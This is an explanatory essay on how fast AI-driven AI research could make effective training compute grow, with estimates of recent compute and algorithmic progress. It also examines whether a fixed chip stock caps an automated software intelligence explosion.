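# The maximum speed of AI progress: how fast effective training compute could double, and what would stop it

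## The claim that effective compute could double every day

Developers improve AI systems by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Effective training compute combines the two. It is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, relative to those of a fixed reference year. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled roughly every three and a half months.

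The three authors, writing for the research organisation Forethought, then asked how short the doubling time could become once AI systems do the work of improving AI. They answered that a doubling every day or so is conceivable, about 100 times the recent pace. They also gave reasons why progress might never get that fast. One technical limit is the time it takes to train a new model. Human bottlenecks, meaning delays that come from people's choices or institutions, such as regulation, safety review or war, could also slow progress. And progress might run into physical limits before it had finished speeding up.

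### What effective compute measures

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute in the reference year. A year later it trains another with 400 units, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given level of capability with a quarter of the compute. Training efficiency has risen fourfold, so the new run has 400 × 4 = 1,600 units of effective compute, which is how much compute the company would have needed to train an equally capable model with the old methods.

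Hernandez and Brown (2020) did an early calculation of this kind at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the arithmetic operations needed to train later designs to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2018 the best design needed 25 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over the same period, so multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

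Such numbers are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. One OOM is about 3.3 doublings, and where factors multiply, their OOMs add. The 7.5 million comes to 6.9 OOMs, of which 5.5 came from more computation and 1.4 from better methods. Better methods therefore supplied about a fifth of the total, and this is the sense in which people speak of a "share" of progress coming from software. (Hernandez and Brown thought that their 25 was probably too low, because their method cannot register the gain from making a capability possible for the first time.)

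Growth is also commonly expressed as a doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the growth of raw training computation for leading language models as fivefold a year, 0.7 OOMs a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The table converts the speeds relevant to the daily-doubling claim, with tenfold a year as the reference speed.

| Doubling time | Growth if sustained for a year | OOMs a year | Speed against tenfold a year |
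|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 3.2-fold | 0.5 | 0.5 times |
| 3.6 months | tenfold | 1 | 1 |
| 5 weeks | 1,000-fold | 3 | 3 times |
| 11 days | 10 billion-fold | 10 | 10 times |
| 1 week | a 1 with about 16 zeros | 16 | 16 times |
| 1 day | a 1 with about 110 zeros | 110 | 110 times |

Effective compute is a less reliable measure than this arithmetic suggests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that it is relative to a chosen performance metric and reference model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations save more computation in larger training runs. Measured progress can then look unbounded or non-existent, depending on the older algorithm used for comparison. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an example from that work. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as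 an older design, the LSTM, in a small training run. In a run thirty times larger, it was 26 times as efficient, without any new idea being added.

*GATE* (2025), a paper that models the economics of AI automation, makes two more criticisms of effective compute that matter for very fast doublings. First, the measure ignores the difference between calculations that developers can spread over more chips and calculations that must run one after another, which extra chips or workers cannot speed up. Second, it treats reaching an old capability with less compute as equal to advancing beyond the frontier, though the former may be much easier. A lab might, in an afternoon, double its efficiency at training last year's model without getting any closer to next year's. *GATE* still keeps the concept as a useful abstraction, and it is hard to see how else to compare a gain in software with a gain in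 chips.

### From three and a half months to one day

The 100-fold figure comes from comparing how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes at two growth rates. At tenfold a year, it takes three years, or about 150 weeks. If effective compute doubled every day, it would take ten days, or about 1.5 weeks, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The ratio of those rounded times is 100. Without the rounding it is about 110, as in the table.

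Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced a jump in capability about as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, daily doubling would produce a jump of that size every ten days.

If the stock of chips stayed fixed, software would have to speed up more than effective compute as a whole. Software here means everything other than computing power: algorithms, training data, and post-training enhancements such as fine-tuning, better prompting or the use of tools, which are made after the main training run. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assume that software supplied half of recent progress and growing computing power the other half. Software's half of one OOM a year is a 3.2-fold improvement, or a doubling every 7.2 months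 (about 220 days). To double effective compute every day with no new chips, software would therefore have to improve about 200 times as fast as it recently has. Davidson and Houlden use the same factor of two in their forecasts, where they count three years of overall progress from software alone as six years of software progress. Evidence about how much automation could speed up software research should therefore be compared with the required factor of 200, at least while chips are fixed.

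Davidson and colleagues argue for the one-day figure in a few paragraphs of an appendix. For software, they argue that developers could implement and test some post-training enhancements within a day. For chip production, they point out that fruit flies double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days. On chip technology, they say only that it is hard to know. Their argument supports a doubling time of "days" for software and chip production, which becomes "every day or so" only in their last sentence. The difference matters because a doubling every three days would be about 37 times the recent pace, and a doubling every week 16 times.

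### Three feedback loops

The claim that effective compute could double every day depends on feedback loops, because nobody expects human researchers to reach that speed. In each loop, AI improves an input to AI development, and the better input yields better AI, which improves the input further. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three such loops by what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI systems do the research and engineering of an AI company. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes an estimated time of about three months, though post-training enhancements take much less. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that manufacturers use. Factories can start on a new chip design within weeks. Making enough of the new chips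 to matter takes many months, and matching the entire existing stock might take a year, if Nvidia's revenue from AI chips is a fair guide. In the chip production loop, AI and robots run the factories, along with the mining and transport that supply them, and build new factories, which takes years.

The authors expect the software loop to start first, followed by chip research and then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies own both the workflows and the data they would need to automate it. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, and the experiments are physical. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly. The later loops would add to the earlier ones, and better technology could shorten the delays in all of them.

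When each turn of the loop takes months, effective compute can average a doubling a day only if every turn brings an astronomical gain. The turns would therefore have to become much shorter.

In a software intelligence explosion, the software loop alone makes AI progress rapid and accelerating, with the stock of chips fixed. It starts from full automation of AI research, which Forethought calls ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Davidson and Houlden define ASARA as AI that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed.

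### From Good to the 2025 paper

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying idea in a 1965 paper, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats as the source of the singularity concept. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In that famous passage, he did not estimate how fast this would happen.

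In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky turned Good's paragraph into a question about growth rates by asking how much further improvement a mind gets when it reinvests its gains in improving itself. He thought the explosion could last anywhere from seconds to years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours, or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

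*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for an online reading group on the book, called the chapter's case for faster takeoffs weak. It argued that unused stocks of hardware or written knowledge could give an AI a sudden boost only once, and that people had probably used up both already. The case then rested on the expectation that the effort going into AI would grow enormously, and the post called for a better argument for that.

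Bostrom's "days" are the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas the "day" in the 2025 paper is the time for one doubling. At one doubling a day, a thousandfold increase takes ten days and a millionfold increase takes twenty. Even the paper's theoretical maximum would therefore be too slow for a takeoff in minutes or hours, unless less than one doubling separated human-level AI from superintelligence. Davidson and colleagues also think an extremely sudden change is unlikely, because every feedback loop has delays. They estimate that the handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress would take months to decades.

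### Speed, acceleration and distance

People who argue about an intelligence explosion often confuse four questions: how fast AI is progressing now, whether progress would accelerate, how fast it could get, and how far it could go.

The present speed is a matter of measurement, with all the trouble over reference points described above.

Progress accelerates when each step in capability takes less time than the one before. With chips fixed, this happens only if the returns to software research, written *r*, are greater than 1, where *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress can also jump in speed once without continuing to accelerate. When AI takes over from human researchers, the effective workforce grows suddenly, and software progress might become several times faster (Davidson and Houlden's median guess is eight times) but then slow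 down again because *r* is below 1.

Although delays and serial time determine the top speed, how much further effective compute can grow depends on the effective limit, the level beyond which nobody can in practice improve software, chips or chip production. Davidson and colleagues very roughly estimate that 13 orders of magnitude of improvement remain in software, 6 in chip technology and 5 in chip production, without using solar energy captured in space. Those 24 orders of magnitude are about 80 doublings, so at one doubling a day, effective compute would reach the limit in under three months.

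Peak speed is the fastest rate reached, while yearly average speed is the total progress over a year, so a peak "100 times faster" does not mean a hundred years of progress in a year. If effective compute doubled every day for ten days and grew at its recent rate for the rest of the year, the ten days would contribute 3 OOMs and the other 355 days almost 1. The peak would be about 100 times the recent speed, but the average for the year would be only four times the recent speed.

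Davidson and Houlden forecast the average pace of AI progress in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, that the stock of chips stays constant and that nobody pauses for safety or legal review. They give about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of overall progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. They do not expect thirty years of progress in one year without a major change of paradigm. They also allow about a 10 per cent chance of ten years' progress within four months, which is thirty times the recent pace.

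Davidson and colleagues give no probability for the one-day doubling. They say they are reasoning about theoretical limits, not giving an all-things-considered estimate. Tom Davidson is an author of both papers, and he can consistently consider a hundredfold speed conceivable while not expecting a thirtyfold average over a year, because the hundredfold speed would need to last only a few days.

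## How fast effective training compute doubles now

Davidson and colleagues calculated their doubling time of about three months from two estimates, which they give in a footnote. They estimated that training compute had been growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these give growth of 12.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 3.3 months. They rounded the growth rate to tenfold, which lengthens the doubling time to 3.6 months. Newer estimates of the two factors change the doubling time much more than this rounding does.

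### Counting the computation

Growth in computation is the easier factor to measure. Researchers estimate the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in each training run and fit a trend through the largest runs. The size of a model and the amount of training data together give a good estimate, but many developers publish neither, so Epoch AI has to use indirect evidence. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch inferred between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch based its estimate on the likely size of an older model and marked the result as speculative.

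These errors affect the estimated growth rate only modestly, because growth has been so fast. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the estimates for all the newest models were three times too high or too low, yearly growth would still be between about fourfold and sixfold, which matches Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval.

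Older measurements agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of four- to fivefold a year for all notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models within leading companies. For AI models of every kind since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold a year. With threefold annual progress in algorithms, raising compute growth from 4.2-fold to fivefold a year shortens the doubling time only from 100 days to 93. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

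### Measuring better methods

The estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year usually comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much less computation it took each year to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the main training run on a large body of text. Their statistical model assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue. Parker Whitfill has objected that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The newsletter's author, who worked on the 2024 paper, concedes that this could be a devastating rebuttal. With updated data, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

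Measuring progress over a longer period is also difficult because, within a year or two of a benchmark's release, the best models score close to 100 per cent and it can no longer distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve, determined by the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Many of the 179 models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, which made it possible to place every model and benchmark on the scale. The capability of the best models has risen by 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

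They then split the rise between computation and methods with a simple equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is a model's capability and F is the computation used to train it. The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the part of capability that computation does not explain, which is taken as the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's gain from computation alone, a lab would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much computation.

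The sixfold figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the slope, k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a slope of 0.20 and fourfold progress a year. The LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and twentyfold, because if added computation raises capability less, better methods must account for more of the observed rise. The confidence intervals for the three families run from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

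The equation can also give the total growth of effective compute without a guess at how much computation the closed labs used. Dividing the full 0.55 units a year by 0.168 implies 26-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 77 days. Slopes between 0.12 and 0.20 give doubling times between 55 and 92 days. These estimates still assume that a slope measured on Meta's open models holds for other developers' models.

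### Catching up is faster than advancing

The highest estimates are of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured it for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took a series of capability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model.

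The slopes of the lines range from about twofold a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another, with a median of 16-fold. Scher also calculated a mean weighted by his own judgement of each level, which came to 57-fold and which he rounds to 60. He does not fully believe either number, and expects roughly 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

In the comments under Scher's post, a critic suspected that the result came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of computation for what they could do. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the weighted mean and 16-fold for the median, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remained, including that developers may tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also shift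 some computation from training to use, so training computation alone understates what a capability requires. Still, the critic agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress and forecast that the computation needed for one capability level would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

This doesn't mean that the frontier moves 60-fold a year. Catching up takes little compute partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so a lab that has only trained with a given compute budget cannot use distillation to exceed the capabilities it has already reached with that budget.

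The table combines fivefold growth in computation with each estimate for software, and includes the 2025 paper's factors for comparison. The target is one doubling a day, so if doubling now takes 100 days, for example, progress would have to become 100 times faster.

| Yearly growth: computation × software | Combined | Doubling time in days | Doubling time of software alone, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
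| 4.2 × 3, Davidson and colleagues before rounding | 12.6-fold | 100 | 230 |
| 5 × 3, newer figure for computation | 15-fold | 93 | 230 |
| 5 × 6, Ho and colleagues | 30-fold | 74 | 141 |
| 5 × 10, best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 50-fold | 65 | 110 |
| 5 × 16, MIRI, median for catch-up | 80-fold | 58 | 91 |
| 5 × 60, MIRI, weighted mean for catch-up | 300-fold | 44 | 62 |

Estimates of software progress range from threefold to sixtyfold, but this changes how much doubling would have to speed up to become daily by only about a factor of two, because doubling times depend on the logarithm of the growth rate. The 2025 paper's "100 times faster" is therefore surprisingly robust as a rough figure. The sixfold estimate, which seems the best published one for the frontier, gives about 74 times.

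Part of that shrinkage, however, is only a change of units. The observed jumps in capability took the same amount of time whichever estimate of effective compute growth is right, so a higher estimate implies that each doubling adds less capability. If effective compute really grew 30-fold a year, the three years behind a jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 contained a 27,000-fold increase, not a thousandfold one. At one doubling a day, such a jump would then take about 15 days instead of ten.

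The last column applies if the stock of chips is fixed. The newer figures support Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software and computation contribute equally. If computation grows fivefold a year and software sixfold, software's share is 53 per cent. Their inputs are inconsistent, however. They assume that software and computation combined grow tenfold a year, which with an even split implies that software doubles every 7.2 months. But they start their simulation from a recent software doubling time of three months, or 16-fold growth a year. That is within the range of current estimates for software, but faster than the growth they assume for software and computation combined.

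### Gains that appear only at scale

Every row of the table treats progress in software as a single multiplier that applies equally to training runs of any size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives good reason to doubt that. It undid the improvements in a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so the measured gain over an LSTM, the older design, was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous estimates for untested improvements, the paper could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

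The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling close most of that gap. The second change corrected the rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. Both changes save more computation as runs get larger. Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold saving and the new scaling rule a further 3.7-fold. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two large changes supply 88 per cent of that total.

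The paper gives an example of how the choice of baseline affects measured growth rates. Suppose a lab invents nothing new. Every year it trains a Transformer with a mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network handles each input), using about four times as much computation as the year before. Compared with an LSTM, the lab's software appears to get 63 per cent more efficient every year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so its measured growth is zero.

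If this is right, multiplying 5 by 3 or 6 is misleading, since some of the software factor exists only because computation keeps growing. A forecaster who assumes the chips are fixed therefore cannot drop the 5 and keep the 6. A gain of less than 100-fold in small runs over eleven years is at most 1.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 20 months. From that rate, software progress would have to speed up about 600-fold to reach a doubling every day, compared with the 141-fold the table suggests. The true figure could be quite different for a lab that froze its computation now, because its runs would be far larger, but nobody has measured it.

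The evidence for scale-dependence is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to the training runs of 2023 spans several orders of magnitude. The paper acknowledges that more careful tuning of LSTMs at every size might narrow the difference. It also leaves out innovations after 2023, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, and reports no experiments on training data.

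Data may be the bigger omission. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times as efficient, yet the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. The newsletter argues that much of the difference comes from better data, which developers now filter heavily, generate with other models and aim at the tasks they care about. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if the gains come only with scale. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Neither data nor scale seems to explain the measured total by itself. Gains from better data might continue with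 a fixed stock of chips, but gains from scale would not.

### Training compute in 2026

Outsiders can no longer easily check whether training computation is still growing fivefold a year. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would be about ten times higher by late 2026. Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier growth to project that around 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

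Labs may have done larger runs without disclosing them, and they may also have found better uses for the chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use much of their compute for experiments that test training recipes before an expensive run. Without such tests, a large run can bring little advantage. Grok 4's developers trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch's newsletter estimates that GPT-5 matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. The size of the largest run is therefore now a poor guide to how much compute the best model needed.

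Developers' total computing capacity and spending give indirect evidence of how fast training compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers combined. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's growth at threefold. Epoch AI also estimates that each dollar buys about 49 per cent more chip performance every year, so the two companies' total computation may be growing 4.5- to sixfold a year. That would be enough to sustain the earlier trend in training compute if training kept a constant share of the total, but the labs do not publish that share. The estimate of fivefold annual growth is therefore sound for 2020 to 2025 but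 remains an assumption for 2026.

### Whether AI has already raised the rate

Capabilities are easier to observe than training budgets, and they started to rise faster in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper to continuously updated data. As of Epoch AI's update of 5 November 2026, the frontier of the index had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

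Ho and colleagues looked for such a break statistically and found one in April 2024, when the frontier's yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units, a factor of 1.95. With their average slope of 0.168, the doubling time of effective compute would have fallen from about 121 days to 62. That conversion is shaky, because the slope comes from models that predate reasoning training. The break itself is also uncertain, because their detector reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. But a separate measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, also began to grow faster in 2024, with its doubling time falling from seven months to four.

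The acceleration is probably real, but it is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The most likely cause is reasoning models, a new technique that spread through the industry. Since they arrived, the index has risen in a straight line. If AI's contribution to research were compounding strongly, the line should be curving upwards by now, unless that contribution has been offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, such as in the growth of training runs.

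This is also why Anthropic's test requires a sustained twofold acceleration that the company can attribute to AI. The jump in 2024 would almost have met a twofold threshold on speed alone. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, though it thinks AI is speeding up its work to some degree. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the documentation for two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where Anthropic cites "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" as a reason to limit the help that Claude gives to people building frontier language models.

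By the developer's own account, AI's help in mid-2026 was real but less than doubled the pace. Even a sustained doubling would only cut the 74 days in the table to 37. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six newer models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

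## How much a fixed stock of chips limits faster research

Full automation would give an AI company an enormous number of researchers but no extra chips. With a fixed stock of chips, software would have to improve about 200 times as fast as it has recently for effective compute to double every day. Whether software could improve that fast depends largely on how much compute each discovery requires.

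Sceptics argue that AI research needs a lot of compute because nobody can work out from theory alone which changes to a model's design or training will help, so researchers have to run experiments. Good researchers waste less compute by picking promising ideas and stopping failing runs early, but there is a limit to how much they can save. With a fixed stock of chips, the pace of research must therefore approach a maximum that adding researchers cannot raise. They add that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last and the pace eventually falls.

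The disagreement is mostly about how much compute researchers could save. Suppose one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement. Researchers with perfect judgement would skip the other nineteen and progress twenty times as fast. To go faster still, they would have to learn as much from smaller experiments, find bigger improvements, or do without experiments altogether.

### A formula for the ceiling

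Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a "constant elasticity of substitution" formula. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of cognitive labour. All three equal 1 at today's levels, where 1 per cent more compute raises the pace by α per cent. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

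With the stock of chips fixed, K stays at 1 and the formula becomes Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows (at ρ = −1, it is 1/L), so Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

The table gives the ceilings for α = 0.5. The last column shows the pace with 900 times today's labour, the 30 × 30 increase in Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation.

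| ρ | σ | Ceiling on the pace of software progress | Pace with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2x | 2.0x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4x | 3.7x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6x | 4.8x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x | 10x |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | about 100x | 13x |
| 0 | 1 | none | 30x |

A 200-fold speed-up requires ρ to be above about −0.13. Davidson was told that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. If α were 0.5 and ρ for AI research fell in that range, effective compute could never double daily without new chips.

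The ceiling depends as much on α as on ρ. At ρ = −0.2, it is about 410x for α = 0.3, 32x for α = 0.5 and about 6x for α = 0.7. α can be estimated from budgets, because a company that spends efficiently divides its money between inputs according to how much each contributes. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59 to 75 per cent of research spending, with a central estimate of two-thirds. Raising α from 0.5 to two-thirds would lower the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32x to under 8x.

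Researchers' own guesses suggest a much higher ceiling. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, reports interviews with AI researchers, who thought they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This implies a weight of only about 0.22, which would put the ceiling at roughly 1,900x. Two reasonable ways of estimating α therefore give ceilings of 8x and 1,900x for the same ρ, so it would be a mistake to read the table as a forecast.

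A 200-fold speed-up would be hard even without a ceiling. At ρ = 0 and α = 0.5, it takes 40,000 times today's labour. If compute's weight is two-thirds, it takes 8 million times. AIs that do research also need chips, which are then unavailable for experiments. This competition for chips has already begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

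### Borrowing an estimate from factories

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the sceptical case in a 2025 post for Epoch AI. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. For American manufacturing, the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett concluded that with a similar ρ for AI research, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell how they got this limit on total improvement. He reconstructed their argument as a limit on speed, in which software could never progress more than six times as fast as today if ρ is −0.4.

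Davidson objects that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas full automation would change it by a factor of hundreds or more. In the formula with α = 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4, by 40 per cent if it is −0.2 and by 41 per cent if it is 0. No realistic data set could use differences that small to distinguish a ceiling of 6x from no ceiling. This is a strong reason to distrust the factory estimate, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is high, because the true curve might flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

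He also points out that economists' data cover changes in the number of workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If a brilliant researcher is just equivalent to several ordinary ones, L rises but the ceiling doesn't, because the ceiling already assumes infinite labour. Ability raises the ceiling only if it gets more out of each experiment, as with the researchers who skip the nineteen failures. The survey suggests that it does, since a sixfold gain with the same chips would slightly exceed the ceiling for ρ = −0.4. Still, these are eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company. Faster thinking probably helps less than better thinking, because it doesn't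 shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

Davidson's most important reply is that the same chips can run more experiments as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given capability, so K effectively doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, notes that better algorithms have already made experiments more efficient.

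A sceptic can answer that old capability levels are not worth studying, and that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. A lab can run a hundred experiments that each use 1 per cent of its compute, and better software does not change that number, because it improves both the experiments and the largest run. If research needs experiments of that relative size, K is fixed.

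Davidson objects that if this answer were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. The argument is suggestive, but part of the measured progress came from gains that appear only at scale, so growing training runs may have hidden a slowdown in research.

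Davidson's remaining replies are weaker. Bottlenecks tend to look milder in long-run data, perhaps because people invent methods that suit whichever input is plentiful. He suggests that AI could reorganise research in this way within days or weeks, which seems optimistic because the AI would have to test the new methods on the same chips. He adds that some approaches to improving AI, such as scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), need few large experiments, and that developers would switch to whichever approach compute limits least. Nobody knows how much progress the approaches that need few large experiments could produce on their own.

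Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x fairly implausible. He is inferring ρ from a judgement about the ceiling, so the formula adds little evidence. The difference between −0.2 and 0 also matters sooner than he thinks. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is already 10x at −0.2 and 32x at 0, whereas he says the difference hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

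### Whether small experiments predict large runs

If a lab can find improvements with experiments a hundredth the size of its largest run, it can do a hundred experiments with the compute that run uses. If experiments can be ten million times smaller than the largest run, chips hardly limit research.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) presents research from XLab, a group at the University of Chicago. Josephson reports that the improvements that raise capabilities most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If this pattern continues, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could make many small improvements but would struggle to find one as important as the Transformer.

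A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post disputed this, saying that researchers originally found the three largest advances the post covers in experiments of about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly an hour's work for one H100, a common AI chip, and about ten million times less than a frontier training run uses. The three advances are the Transformer, the mixture of experts and multi-query attention, which makes a model cheaper to run. The commenter argued that an improvement doesn't have to work equally well in a small experiment, as long as the experiment lets researchers predict that it will work in a large one.

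The commenter is probably right about discovery. In the comparison described earlier, the Transformer was already six times as efficient as the LSTM in the smaller run. Researchers limited to small runs would have chosen the right design, even if they underestimated its value.

Validation is harder. The three examples are successes picked with hindsight, so they do not show how many other ideas looked just as good in small runs and then failed in large ones. A lab that cannot tell which ideas will fail has to test them all at larger scale. It can save compute by testing several changes in one large run, but if the result disappoints, it may not know which change was responsible. Better theory or better extrapolation would help, and automated researchers might supply both. But nobody has yet published a measurement of how often predictions from small experiments hold at the frontier.

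### What AI companies' spending shows

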